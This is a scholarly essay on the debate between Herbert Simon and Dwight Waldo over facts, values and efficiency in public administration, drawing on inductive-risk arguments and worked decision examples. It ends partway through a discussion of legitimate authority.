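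The footnote does not damage Simon's scheme, because even if every decision involves values, one can still examine its factual premises separately. The library, for example, can count its late visitors without first deciding whether it should open for them.

By June, Waldo seems to have recognised part of this. He wrote in a note to his rejoinder that, "as I now understand it", all decisions flow in part from unproved value premises. The wording suggests he learned this from Simon's reply.

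### What Simon left to officials

Waldo had some excuse for his reading, however. Simon comes close to using the phrase "factual decisions" in the opening chapter, where he calls decisions "value judgments" so far as they lead to the selection of final goals, and "factual judgments" so far as they implement those goals. The words "so far as" suggest that he had in mind two aspects of a single decision. Even so, he applied both labels to decisions, and a decision about how to implement a goal is not a statement about the observable world.

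The question matters beyond wording because Simon also used the division between fact and value to allocate work between higher authorities and administrators. When a higher authority specifies an organisation's objectives, he writes, the administrator receives the major value premise of his decisions, "leaving to him only the implementation of these objectives". If implementation is a matter of factual judgements, it seems to follow that the administrator makes only factual judgements. Simon gives the example of a fire chief. If the chief could decide that parks mattered more than fire engines, he might turn his department into a recreation department, and nobody could hold him responsible for its work.

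Simon is right about the parks, but a fire chief who never thinks about them still has to answer questions of value. Suppose the council tells him to reduce losses from fire and gives him money for one new station. A station in the crowded old town would save more lives, while one beside the warehouses would save more property. The council's instruction does not settle which he should choose. He can ask the council about the station, but not about every inspection and shift, some of which raise the same question on a smaller scale.

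The opening chapter illustrates the problem with a city recreation department that wants to improve children's health, give them good ways to spend their free time and prevent delinquency, and has similar aims for adults. Its administrator may never compare these aims. Yet if most of his programme consists of athletics for adolescent boys, he has in practice given that aim a large weight, and Simon says that he "cannot avoid the implications of his actual decisions". An official who is given several objectives but not told their relative importance therefore has to make value judgements while implementing them.

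Simon's word "major" leaves room for this, because an official who receives his major value premise from above may still supply minor ones, though the phrase "only the implementation" leaves much less. In the third chapter, Simon says more explicitly that administrative agencies have to make many value judgements and should respond to the community's values well beyond those written into law. So the book does not claim overall that officials deal only in facts. Waldo's footnote does not refute Simon's logic, but it is a fair objection to the passages that describe the official's share of the work as though it contained no values.

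### Body and soul

In his rejoinder, Waldo shifted the argument to whether any decision can be purely factual. In a note, he used a theological analogy to give what he called a crude understanding of Simon's distinction. Fact and value, he wrote, "are like body and soul, distinct in essence", subject to different laws, joined in life and "separable only at the will of God". He objected that a distinction that holds only in logic is of little use to people who have to act. He thought that facts about people and action are fused with values.

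The comparison is less damaging than it sounds. An administrator can vary the factual and value premises of a decision separately, whereas a believer cannot remove the soul from a living body to see what changes. For the new street, the city can keep its aims fixed and ask what it would build if concrete cost twice as much. It can also keep the engineers' estimates fixed and ask what it would build if it cared more about safety. Simon's distinction also helps council members find out what they disagree about. If two of them accept the same estimates and still want different streets, further engineering studies are unlikely to settle their disagreement.

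Waldo's point has more force against the ordinary vocabulary of administration. Suppose an inspector reports that an office is overstaffed. His report combines a fact, perhaps that nine clerks answer forty letters a day, with a standard, perhaps that a clerk ought to answer at least ten. A careful reader can separate the two, but inspectors rarely state them separately, and a busy superior who takes "overstaffed" as a finding of fact adopts the inspector's standard without considering it.

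In *The Study of Public Administration* (1955), Waldo objected that the separation of facts from values was turning from a tool for analysing decisions into a programme of action. Under such a programme, politicians supply the values and officials handle the facts. This division looks much like the politics–administration dichotomy that Simon and Waldo had both rejected, and Simon's example of the fire chief comes close to it.

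The distinction does not force anyone to take this step, though. Someone can accept the distinction and conclude that officials should state their value premises openly so that others can dispute them, as Waldo asked scholars to do. His request would make little sense if nobody could tell a value premise from a factual one. Simon also had a separate reason for restricting what officials consider. He argued that an administrator who had to assess each decision against the whole range of human values could not decide rationally, because the task is beyond human powers. This claim about how much one person can think about would need an answer even if Waldo were right about everything else. It supports giving officials a limited set of values to work with, but not telling them that they use none.

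### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

These objections do not apply to factual premises themselves. An official may agree that her decision rests partly on values and still believe that the engineer's report she relies on contains none. A more radical argument is that even the report contains values. Neither Waldo nor Simon used this argument in 1952, although some of the work it draws on had already been published.

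Richard Rudner made the best-known early statement of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), and credited its substance to several predecessors, including the statistician Abraham Wald. Philosophers now call it the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim on incomplete evidence.

Rudner began by discarding some easier arguments. Having a science at all involves a value judgement, and so does choosing which problem to study, but a defender of value-free science can reply that people make those judgements before the research starts. Scientists also have personal biases, but the defender can call these a fault that good method should reduce. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement within the method itself. He argued as follows:

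1. A scientist, as a scientist, accepts or rejects hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So a scientist, as a scientist, makes value judgements.

Rudner argued that we would demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. He also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question in terms of probability.

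Statisticians make such choices openly when they select a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting the hypothesis under test if it is true. The textbook that Rudner quotes gives 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent as the usual levels and says there is nothing sacred about them. If a profession fixes one level for everyone, it has made the choice for its members. In medical trials, as Manski describes, doctors commonly keep the existing treatment unless a test rejects the hypothesis that the new one does equally well on average. This convention puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. That may be sensible when the old one works and the new one has unpleasant side effects, but less so for a fatal disease with no good treatment.

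Rudner's argument applies to Simon because, under Simon's own definition, a statement is factual "however conjectural" it is. "This bridge will carry lorries" is therefore a factual premise whether the engineer is 60 or 99 per cent sure of it. Someone still has to decide how sure she must be before the city opens the bridge, and if Rudner is right, they cannot decide that from the evidence alone.

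### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, attacked Rudner's first premise. He agreed that scientists who accepted hypotheses would have to make value judgements, but denied that accepting them is a scientist's job. He argued that a scientist should assign each hypothesis a probability on the available evidence and leave others to decide how to act on it.

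Jeffrey's main example was a batch of polio vaccine. Technicians test a sample, find no active virus and conclude that the whole batch is probably safe. A similar test might give the same probability that a batch of ball bearings for roller skates is sound. Rudner would say that we might use the bearings but throw away the vaccine, because the consequences of error are so different. But someone who knows only the hypothesis that the vaccine contains no active virus cannot tell what these consequences are. The vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and the probability might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. The difficulty is worse for a general law of nature, because people will rely on it for many purposes, and the consequences of a mistake will differ for each.

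If Jeffrey is right, an adviser can report that a claim is 60 per cent likely and leave every value premise to the administrator. This separates facts from values more cleanly than anything in Simon's opening chapter, and Simon's defenders could adopt it without giving up any important part of his scheme.

Jeffrey based his account of choice on the Bayes criterion, which recommends the action with the greatest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone thinks the ice on Lake Carnegie is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would enjoy skating as much as she would dislike a soaking. Her expected value from skating is positive, so the criterion recommends skating. She cannot match her action to her doubts by skating a little, because, as Jeffrey points out, she cannot choose to fall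 only partway in.

### When to act on an uncertain claim

The Bayes criterion gives a simple rule for acting on an uncertain claim. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *M* the loss from ignoring it if it is true. Each loss is how much worse the result is than that of the right choice.

| | Claim is true (probability *p*) | Claim is false (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected loss |
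|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the claim | 0 | *F* | (1 − *p*)*F* |
| Ignore the claim | *M* | 0 | *pM* |

Acting is better when its expected loss is smaller, that is, when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*). Dividing by *F* + *M* then gives the rule, which is to act on the claim when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

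Suppose a forecaster tells a town that there is a 60 per cent chance of frost tonight. The parks office could respond by cancelling an outdoor concert. If it cancels and the night is mild, it disappoints the whole audience unnecessarily, a loss of 9. If it goes ahead and there is a frost, the audience is cold but still hears the music, a loss of 1. The roads office could respond by salting the hills. Salting them on a mild night is a loss of 1, while leaving an icy hill unsalted is a loss of 4.

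| | *p* | *F* | *M* | Threshold | Expected loss if it acts | Expected loss if it does not | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks office: cancel the concert | 0.6 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Hold the concert |
| Roads office: salt the hills | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Salt the hills |

The two offices believe the same forecast and are right to respond to it differently. Agreeing on the probability of frost does not settle what either should do. Someone must also decide how bad each mistake would be, so neither decision is purely factual. The example also favours Jeffrey, because a forecaster could have supplied the 60 per cent without knowing about the concert or the hills.

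But suppose the forecaster leaves out the probability and reports frost only when she is at least 90 per cent sure. Tonight she reports no frost. That suits the parks office, but the roads office leaves the hills unsalted, and its expected loss rises from 0.4 to 2.4. She has used a threshold that suits a concert for a decision about icy roads, though she may think she has only reported the weather.

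### Answers to Jeffrey

Rudner had answered an objection like Jeffrey's three years before Jeffrey published it. He argued that a scientist who states that the probability of a hypothesis is *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. Accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, so she still has to make them.

This answer is inadequate as it stands. The forecaster can be 60 per cent confident of frost, and tell the town so, without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. If she had to accept one, she would presumably have to ask how probable that hypothesis was, then how probable her answer was, and so on without end. Jeffrey can say that she has a degree of belief and simply reports it.

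A more convincing answer is that the forecaster has to make decisions before she arrives at a number, including which instruments to trust, which odd readings to throw out and which model to use. The philosopher Heather Douglas discussed an example from toxicology in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Researchers had exposed rats to dioxin, an industrial poison, and different pathologists later examined slides of the same rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who counts these as tumours will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who leaves them out. Any probability of harm that a scientist calculates from the slides will depend partly on that choice.

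The pathologist could instead give each slide a probability of showing a tumour. That would help, but she would still have to take some things as settled, such as that the laboratory had prepared the tissue properly. Nobody can attach a probability to everything before starting work. So a scientist has to accept some claims, and each time she could be wrong in a way that harms someone.

Douglas also considers whether society might free scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors. In a 2007 passage that *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes, she observes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. In the rule above, the loss *M* from ignoring a real heart attack is far greater than the loss *F* from a needless examination, so doctors act even when the probability of a heart attack is low. Douglas thinks we expect everyone to consider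 the consequences of their mistakes in this way, and she sees no reason to exempt scientists.

Even if Douglas is right, it does not follow that values determine the facts. The rat either had a tumour or did not, regardless of the harm that would come from missing one. Values properly enter when the pathologist decides what to do about her doubt. Simon can therefore keep his definition of a factual premise as a statement that is true or false. But he can't safely assume that experts make no value judgement when they decide such a premise is good enough to pass to an administrator.

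Organisations make the problem worse because their members draw conclusions from evidence and then pass on the conclusions without the evidence. James March and Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). After a report has gone through three offices, "probably frost, though one station disagrees" may have become "frost". Simon had earlier defined accepting authority, in *Administrative Behavior*, as letting another person's decision guide one's behaviour without examining its merits. He added that authority in this sense can run upwards, as when an executive adopts his secretary's recommendation about file cabinets without looking into it. By the same reasoning, a fire chief who acts on his engineer's finding that a building is safe, without asking how sure she is, has accepted her authority on both the building's condition and how much risk is tolerable.

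Jeffrey's advice to report the probability would prevent much of this, so it is good advice even if no scientist can follow it perfectly. It is hardest to follow when the evidence does not yield a single probability. Jeffrey acknowledged that the leading statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning one, and he did not present his own position as fully satisfactory.

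Manski recommends that researchers report a range in such cases. He works on partial identification, the study of how far data can narrow down an answer when researchers add only assumptions they can defend. The result is often a pair of bounds. He criticises his fellow economists for giving governments exact predictions that depend on assumptions they cannot support, which he calls "incredible certitude". He argues that a government can make a reasonable choice without first accepting one of several theories that fit the data equally well. He also quotes the philosophers Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt, who wrote in 2022 that the debate over whether such values have a legitimate role in science "has largely come to a close". Manski does not say whether they are right, but he thinks values are clearly unavoidable when scientific uncertainty limits what a society can learn about its policies.

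Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a number nobody can defend, but it leaves the administrator with another choice. Suppose the forecaster can say only that the chance of frost is between 50 and 95 per cent, a range that includes the parks office's threshold of 90 per cent. The office's expected loss is between 0.45 and 4.5 if it cancels the concert, and between 0.5 and 0.95 if it goes ahead. A cautious office might apply Wald's minimax criterion, which Jeffrey called a counsel of extreme pessimism, and hold the concert because the highest expected loss is smaller. An office that compared the lowest expected losses would cancel. Both offices would have the same forecast and agree on how bad each mistake would be, so neither could show from the facts that the other had chosen wrongly.

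## Whether efficiency is a neutral measure

An administrator who has settled the facts and the values still needs a rule for choosing between alternatives. Simon's rule was the efficiency criterion, under which the administrator chooses the alternative that gives the largest result for given resources. He considered the rule neutral between values and therefore fit for a science of administration. Waldo directed his charge of nihilism at this claim of neutrality.

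### The criterion and Simon's cautions

Simon had already used efficiency as a criterion in his 1946 attack on the principles of administration. Gulick and others had recommended each principle as a way to raise efficiency, so Simon could ask whether it did. When he reworded the principle of specialisation to remove its defects, he was left with the claim that an agency becomes more efficient by specialising "in the direction which will lead to greater efficiency", which was indisputable but of no use to administrators.

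In the same article, Simon stated the efficiency criterion in two parts. Among alternatives that cost the same, an administrator should choose the one that achieves most, and among those that achieve the same, the one that costs least. He added that this is a definition of good administrative behaviour, because it gives no advice about how to achieve more. In *Administrative Behavior*, he wrote that the criterion is completely neutral about which goals an agency should pursue.

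The book's ninth chapter discusses why the criterion is hard to apply outside business. A shop can subtract what it spends from what it earns, because money measures both. A public library lends its books for free, so the librarian needs another measure of what its spending achieves. Before the war, Simon had worked on such measures with Clarence Ridley, who ran the national association of city managers, and they had distinguished an agency's activity from its results. A fire department can count its inspections exactly, but their purpose is to reduce fire losses, which also depend on the weather and on how people build. In his preface, Simon complained that the field had "only a very imperfect ability to tell what has happened" in its administrative experiments. Few studies had convinced him that their conclusions about effectiveness followed from their evidence.

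Simon also warned that a measure of results can leave out values that the means affect. His example was Prohibition, which was meant to bring about temperance. Enforcing it raised so many questions about personal liberty and police methods that these soon mattered more to people than temperance did. He concluded that an administrator can seldom separate means from ends completely, because different ways of reaching a goal are rarely equally acceptable in all other respects.

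This warning answers a common complaint about efficiency. Marshall Dimock, another student of administration, had written in 1936 that mechanical efficiency was coldly calculating and inhuman. Simon could reply that an agency that treats people cruelly to save money has left part of the result out of its accounts and should correct them before applying the criterion. But to correct the accounts, someone has to decide how much the cruelty matters compared with the money, and there is no established figure for that.

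### A claims office with two plans

Suppose an office that settles flood damage claims has an operating budget of $100,000 for the year, separate from the fund that pays claimants. Rural claims take longer because an inspector has to travel. The office is choosing between two plans.

| | Urban claims settled | Rural claims settled | Total | Running cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | $100 |
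| Plan B | 600 | 300 | 900 | about $111 |

If the result is the number of claims settled, A is more efficient. Now suppose that a rural claim counts *w* times as much as an urban one. The score for plan A is 900 + 100*w* and the score for plan B is 600 + 300*w*. B is better when

600 + 300*w* > 900 + 100*w*,

that is, when 200*w* > 300, or *w* > 1.5.

The threshold is 1.5 because B settles 200 more rural claims and 300 fewer urban ones than the other plan, at the same total cost. If all claims of the same kind cost the same, a rural claim costs 1.5 times as much as an urban one. The office should therefore prefer rural claims only if they matter more than 1.5 times as much. It can work out the relative cost from its records, but not how much the claims matter.

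Facts can still help someone choose *w*. A survey could show, for example, that a delay would harm rural families more because they have less in savings. But a council member who knows exactly how much each family would suffer still has to decide how much weight to give the worst cases. Simon treats *w* as a value premise, which others supply to the administrator. According to EBSCO's summary of his view, a good decision comes from considering several criteria and weighting each by its importance.

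Waldo objects that calling the ranking neutral hides *w*. An office that simply counts claims has set *w* at 1. If it writes in its annual report that plan A is more efficient, at $100 a claim instead of $111, a reader could easily take this for a purely factual finding and see nothing to debate. A weight of 1 may well be right, since there is a case for counting every claimant equally. But someone has to make that case, and a council member who believes that no weight is involved will not ask for it.

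Choosing what to count raises the same problem even when nobody mentions weights. Suppose 1,000 urban claims averaging $200 and 300 rural claims averaging $400 are waiting, and the office could also split its budget equally between the two plans.

| What the office measures | Plan A | Plan B | Half of each | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 1,000 | 900 | 950 | Plan A |
| Money reaching claimants | $220,000 | $240,000 | $230,000 | Plan B |
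| Share of claims settled in the worse-served area | 33% | 60% | 67% | Half of each |

All the measures are easy to calculate, and an honest clerk would get the same figures whatever her politics. Measuring money instead of claims has the same effect as setting *w* at 2, because the average rural claim is worth twice as much. Measuring the share settled in the worse-served area does not correspond to any fixed *w*. With a fixed weight, combining half of each plan always scores midway between A and B, so it can never beat both. A council that wants neither area to fall far behind has to consider how the claims are distributed as well as their weighted total.

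### Whether a hearing is an output

Plan C would give every claimant a hearing, a short meeting with an official before the office decides. It costs the same $100,000 and settles 700 urban and 100 rural claims. It ranks last by number of claims settled, with 800.

The office could change this by counting the hearings as well. If a hearing counts *h* times as much as a settled urban claim, and *w* is set at 1 for simplicity, plan C scores 800 + 800*h* against 1,000 for plan A, so C scores higher when *h* exceeds 0.25. Simon's definition of efficiency doesn't rule this out, so a fair procedure can be an output in this sense.

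A council choosing *h* should ask why it wants hearings. One reason is that they prevent mistakes. A claimant may explain why a receipt is missing, and the office then pays a valid claim it would otherwise have refused. If that is the only reason, the office should count correct decisions and needs no separate weight for hearings. The other reason is that people are entitled to be heard before an official decides something important about them, even if the hearing doesn't change the decision. Someone who would still pay for hearings after learning that they never changed an outcome holds this second view. In *The Reformed Welfare State as the Radical Humanist Republic*, Atkinson (2000) sets out the arguments for and against the inherent value of procedure while discussing Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who doubts that procedure has any.

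The second view is hard to reconcile with a score. Suppose that a claimant who needs an interpreter costs twice as much to hear as one who does not. An office that wants to hold as many hearings as possible will drop everyone who needs an interpreter and hear two others in place of each. Its total goes up, but a claimant who was denied a hearing is no better off because strangers received theirs. If democracy means treating persons as ends, as Waldo thought, the office owes her a hearing of her own. A sum of hearings cannot represent that obligation, however large *h* is.

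The office can instead treat the hearing as a constraint. It would rule out any plan that decides a claim without hearing the claimant, then choose the remaining plan that settles the most claims. Plan C now beats A and B because neither is allowed. Simon's theory allows for this. In a 1976 paper on rationality, he called behaviour substantively rational when it suits given goals "within the limits imposed by given conditions and constraints".

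So Simon can accommodate fair procedure, probably in a way Waldo would have accepted. But the efficiency criterion does not show that hearings should be compulsory, or how long a hearing must be to count as one. Two-minute hearings would leave money for more settlements, while two-hour hearings would leave very little. Setting the length requires another value judgement, and the office needs that judgement before it can say which plan is efficient.

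### A dilemma and Simon's answer to it

The example suggests a general argument against calling efficiency neutral:

1. An administrator who applies the efficiency criterion either has a specified output or does not.
2. If she has one, her ranking of the plans depends on the values that went into specifying it, so it is not neutral.
3. If she does not have one, she cannot rank the plans, so the criterion gives her no guidance.
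4. So the criterion is never neutral and useful at the same time.

Simon's parody of the principle of specialisation illustrates the third premise. Telling an agency to do whatever makes it more efficient doesn't help until the agency knows what it is trying to produce.

The third premise has one exception. Suppose a better filing system would let the office settle 950 urban and 120 rural claims for the same $100,000. This beats plan A whatever *w* is, as long as settling either kind of claim is worth something. Councillors who disagree about *w* can therefore still agree to buy the filing system. Much of what reformers meant by efficiency was improvement of this kind, such as stopping an agency from losing its own letters.

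But the exception is narrow. The councillors agree only because they all want claims settled and the new system makes nothing else worse. If it works by keeping the clerks at their desks until nine in the evening, the councillors have to weigh the clerks' lost evenings against the extra settlements. The filing system also doesn't settle the choice between A and B, where one group gains and the other loses.

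Simon's best answer is that the criterion is neutral when read as a conditional, like the advice "if you want the town, attack before dawn." The
statement "if only settled claims matter, and all of them matter equally, choose plan A" is true, and a councillor who thinks a rural claim matters three times as much can accept it. She can also accept that if rural claims have a weight of three, the office should choose plan B, which then scores 1,500 against plan A's 1,200. Neither statement commits her to its condition. This meets the second premise of the dilemma, because the values are in the condition, and the link between the condition and the choice depends on arithmetic and cost.

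Waldo had said nearly the same in *The Administrative State*. In a passage that Quotewise's *Dwight Waldo* reproduces, he wrote that things are efficient or inefficient "for given purposes", and that what is efficient for one purpose may be inefficient for another. He denied that efficiency can be a value by itself and thought that it describes how the parts of a system of values relate to each other. He also asked in that book, "Efficiency for what?", a question that Rosenbloom and McCurdy's *Revisiting Waldo's Administrative State* brought back to present-day readers. The conditional answers it by stating the purpose. The two men had very little to disagree about on the logic of efficiency.

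Waldo and Simon differed over what happens when people use the idea of efficiency. An administrator cannot carry out a conditional statement. Someone in the claims office eventually has to write "choose plan A", and anyone who writes that has accepted the condition. *Science and Values of Administration* (1960), an article in the *Administrative Science Quarterly*, describes an applied science of administration as one that starts from a postulated value and derives the actions that follow from it. Such a science lasts only as long as the people building it agree on what they prefer, and the article concludes that no neutral applied science of administration exists. Simon could accept this and say that the neutral part is the factual study on which the applied science draws. But he also wanted a science that administrators could use to work out how to reach a result, and readers who go to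 it for advice may well forget the condition.

There is a true conditional for every value of *w* and *h*, but the office will work out and publish only a few. It will tend to choose those that use figures it already has, and most offices have better records of settled claims than of how claimants were treated. Its report could therefore favour plan A even if every statement in it were true.

The office could fix this fairly easily by reporting that A is better if a rural claim counts for less than one and a half urban ones, that B is better if it counts for more, and that neither figure takes account of a hearing. The council would then know what it had to decide. Simon's theory allows an expert to write this, and his account of value premises is a good reason to do so. Waldo's objection therefore counts against a way of reporting efficiency that Simon's own distinction can correct.

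### The charge of nihilism

Waldo went further on page 97 of the March essay, where he attacked two positions. The first is that efficiency is central to administration and that a certain amount of democracy should be tolerated because Americans happen to believe in it. Waldo thought this position damaged American society at the root.

Gulick had come close to the first position in a 1937 essay that Waldo cites in a footnote. He called efficiency axiom number one in administration's scale of values, but accepted that a democracy might need inefficient arrangements, such as citizen boards, to educate its people. His position is unstable. If democracy should always prevail when the two conflict, efficiency is not the first axiom. If democracy should prevail only sometimes, an administrator needs a reason other than efficiency for deciding when.

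The second position, which Waldo took to be Simon's, makes efficiency both neutral and central to a science of administration. This is the one that Waldo said commits anyone who really follows it to nihilism. Nihilism here has to mean something like the view that no purpose is better than any other. The argument needs six steps, of which Waldo wrote down only some:

1. Efficiency is neutral between values, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer one purpose to another.
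2. A science of administration should have efficiency as its central concept.
3. Someone who follows a science of administration takes its central concept as her only guide to action.
4. So someone who follows this science has no reason to prefer one purpose to another.
5. To have no such reason is nihilism.
6. So someone who follows this science is committed to nihilism.

The first two steps state the position under attack. Waldo adds the third, which is false as a general claim about sciences. A ship's officer who studies navigation learns to find her position and plot the shortest safe course. She can't use navigation to decide whether to sail to Lisbon or Boston, but she does not conclude that all ports are equally worth visiting. The ship's owner gives her the destination, and her view of whether the voyage is honest comes from neither the owner nor her training in navigation.

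Simon's theory explicitly excludes the third step. He holds that science cannot supply value premises, so a person who followed his whole prescription would have to get them elsewhere. Someone in the claims office with no guide except efficiency could not even choose between plans A and B, because she would have accurate cost figures but no reason to use them.

The third step is more plausible as a prediction about people who work in organisations. In the introduction to the fourth edition of *Administrative Behavior*, Simon lists efficiency with authority, communication and loyalty among the main ways an organisation influences its members. So agencies teach efficiency to their staff, in addition to scholars using it as a concept to describe agencies, and staff who hear about it every day may stop asking about anything else.

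The sociologist Peter Blau described a mild case of this at an American state employment agency in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). For a time the agency counted how many interviews each official held and little else, so officials hurried through interviews and spent less effort on finding people jobs. Managers then began to count job placements and several other things as well. The officials had adopted the purpose that the interview count implied, which nobody had chosen and few would have defended. Waldo's argument is better as a warning about this than about nihilism, because people who believe their measure is neutral still have values and are likely to serve whatever values the measure contains.

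Another version of the charge is that a neutral science can serve bad purposes. Suppose the council quietly tells the claims office to discourage rural claimants. The office could send them longer forms, close its rural branch, or lose their letters. The efficiency criterion ranks these methods by how many claimants each deters for a given sum, just as it ranks honest methods by their results. Simon would say that an official who objects is right to do so but is not objecting as a scientist, and that a chemist asked for a poison is in the same position.

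The comparison with chemistry fits Simon's logic better than his vocabulary. Simon had called the efficiency criterion a definition of good or correct administrative behaviour, but a chemist does not define good conduct as making compounds cheaply. Taken literally, Simon's definition makes an official who loses letters at the lowest cost a good administrator. He plainly meant good relative to a given objective, and his remarks on Prohibition show that he expected an administrator to notice a method's other effects. But a student who learned the definition without reading those remarks would come away with a view much closer to the one Waldo feared.

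Waldo says the charge holds only while someone really follows the prescription, so he was not calling Simon himself a nihilist. He had praised Simon for departing from his own method, and he likewise implies that most people who preach neutral efficiency do not practice it, but pursue efficiency within the limits of their ordinary beliefs about decency and democracy.

The qualification also makes the charge difficult to test, because if a critic points to an efficient official with strong principles, Waldo can answer that she is not following the prescription. If following it includes getting value premises from elsewhere, as Simon intended, then people can follow it and avoid nihilism. If it forbids this, nobody can follow it, because an official with no value premises cannot choose between two plans, and so the warning applies to no one. The charge could then apply only to people who follow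 the prescription in part, such as Blau's interviewers. Waldo was right to worry about them, but their carelessness about values falls well short of nihilism.

### Why efficiency had survived

Waldo attacked efficiency so strongly because he thought it was the only part of the orthodoxy that still had a serious defence, which Simon's book provided. He pointed readers to the first ten years of the *Public Administration Review* as proof that scholars had abandoned the dichotomy. They had moved away from efficiency less decisively. Some gave it less emphasis, some tried to "socialise" it by including human satisfaction among the results, and a few rejected it.

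Waldo also noticed that critics of centralisation often relied on efficiency themselves. They recommended decentralising an agency to make it work better, probably as often as to make it more democratic. This helps explain why efficiency outlasted the other doctrines. Research can show that unity of command slows an agency down, but it cannot show that an agency should prefer a smaller result to a larger one at the same cost. Simon's definition contained no claim about how agencies work, so the evidence that had damaged the principles did not affect it.

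Waldo did not think this justified keeping efficiency as a standard. He thought it was tied, historically and logically, to the dichotomy between politics and administration. If elected politicians set every goal, an official could reasonably judge her work by efficiency alone, because they would already have chosen *w*. But if officials choose goals as they work, as scholars had come to admit, the official in the claims office also needs a standard for choosing *w*. Waldo thought these scholars had kept using efficiency after giving up the doctrine that made it a sufficient standard.

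*Efficiency or Equity*, a *Policy Studies Journal* article from about thirty years later, supports Waldo's diagnosis. It attributes the continued dominance of efficiency to the "stubborn survival" of the dichotomy and to a view of administration as an instrument whose goals come from elsewhere. Kingsley, whom Waldo quotes, had already called it sterile to treat efficiency and economy as superior to every other objective. He wanted scholars to examine administrative techniques in relation to the broad purposes they serve.

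Simon accepted that officials make value judgements. He did not need the dichotomy to describe what they do, because a conditional is equally true whether a council or a clerk supplies the condition. But he did need some account of who ought to supply it. If the clerk in the claims office sets *w* at 1 because her form has a single box for claims, the arithmetic that follows is neutral, but she has made a decision that the rural claimants might have expected their council to make.

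## Who may settle the values, and on what authority

In the third chapter of *Administrative Behavior*, Simon argued that there is no scientific or expert way to make value judgements. A clerk in the claims office can calculate what each plan costs, but in his view no expertise qualifies her to decide how much a rural claim ought to count. He left such questions to democratic institutions, and thought their main justification was that they provide a procedure for validating value judgements.

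Simon uses "validating" in an unusual sense. For him, a factual statement is valid if it agrees with the facts, but people validate a value judgement by fiat, simply by deciding on it. A council that votes to count rural claims double has made a rule that its officials must follow until it votes again, not discovered that those claims matter twice as much.

### Simon's account of democratic control

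Simon gave two reasons why a council can't just decide the ethical questions and leave the factual ones to its officials. First, not every question is purely ethical or purely factual. Councils mostly vote on intermediate values, such as faster settlements, and whether these are worth having depends partly on facts about what they lead to. Second, a council that trusts experts with the facts needs some way to make sure the experts keep to its values.

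He therefore proposed a looser arrangement. Whether a question goes to the legislature or to officials should depend on the relative size of its ethical and factual parts. Legislators have to judge many facts for themselves, so officials should give them the consequences of each alternative as well as a recommendation. Officials may make value judgements on the legislature's behalf, especially uncontroversial ones, but they have to answer for them if anyone disagrees.

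A legislature has time to review only a few of its officials' decisions, but Simon thought the prospect of review would restrain officials. How well this works depends on the penalty. Let *G* be what an official gains by following her own preference instead of the council's, *S* what she loses if the council catches her, and *q* the probability that it reviews her decision. She does better to comply when *qS* > *G*, or *S* > *G*/*q*. If the council examines 20 claims in every 1,000 at random, *q* is 0.02, and the penalty must be more than 50 times the gain. Most councils investigate complaints instead, which raises *q* wherever someone feels wronged and knows whom to tell. A farmer who never learns that the office put urban claims first will not complain, so complaint-based review protects him least.

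Simon's scheme is a theory of democratic control, and it puts him firmly against government by experts. Waldo deliberately said little about such control in his March essay. He admitted near the beginning that readers might expect him to discuss how legislatures control agencies, but he set the subject aside because he was looking for the future frontiers of democracy and considered this a present one. The choice was reasonable for an essay about new theories but less fair to Simon, because readers who knew him only from the essay would hardly guess that he had given elected bodies the last word on values.

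Some later scholars have nevertheless found Simon's theory undemocratic. Davis (1996), in *The Administrative Rational Model and Public Organization Theory*, argues that the theory's fundamental concerns are opposed to what democratic politics requires inside organisations. The criticism has some force, because Simon's officials answer to those above them, which gives the clerk and the flood victims no say in how the office runs. But a legislature can control an agency and also require it to consult people. Bertelli and Schwartz, in *Public Administration and Democracy*, propose that the values built into an agency's procedures should complement political values, and use this principle to judge designs such as participatory policymaking.

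Simon's scheme is more vulnerable on the question of who elects the legislature. When his book came out, the southern states still kept most of their black citizens from voting. An official there who answered faithfully to the state legislature was answering to white voters and enforcing segregation on their behalf. Someone could fairly reply that a legislature chosen this way isn't a democratic institution, but that reply requires a view about what gives a legislature its authority.

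### Waldo's question about authority

Waldo asked for such a view in June. He wrote in a footnote that if Simon's point was that he lacked the "authority" to validate a value judgement, then he was entitled to ask "What makes authority legitimate?" He called this a central question of political theory and said that the positivist answer "is in turn tautological".

A tautology is true by the meaning of its words alone. It is unclear from the footnote which answer Waldo had in mind, but Simon's definition of accepting authority suggests one. He defines it as following someone else's decision without examining its merits. If "legitimate" means only that people accept an authority, then people accept legitimate authority by definition, which does not settle whether they should.

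Waldo may instead have meant that the answer is circular:

1. A value judgement is valid if a democratic procedure has settled it.
2. "Democratic procedures should settle value judgements" is itself a value judgement.
3. So it is valid if a democratic procedure has settled it.

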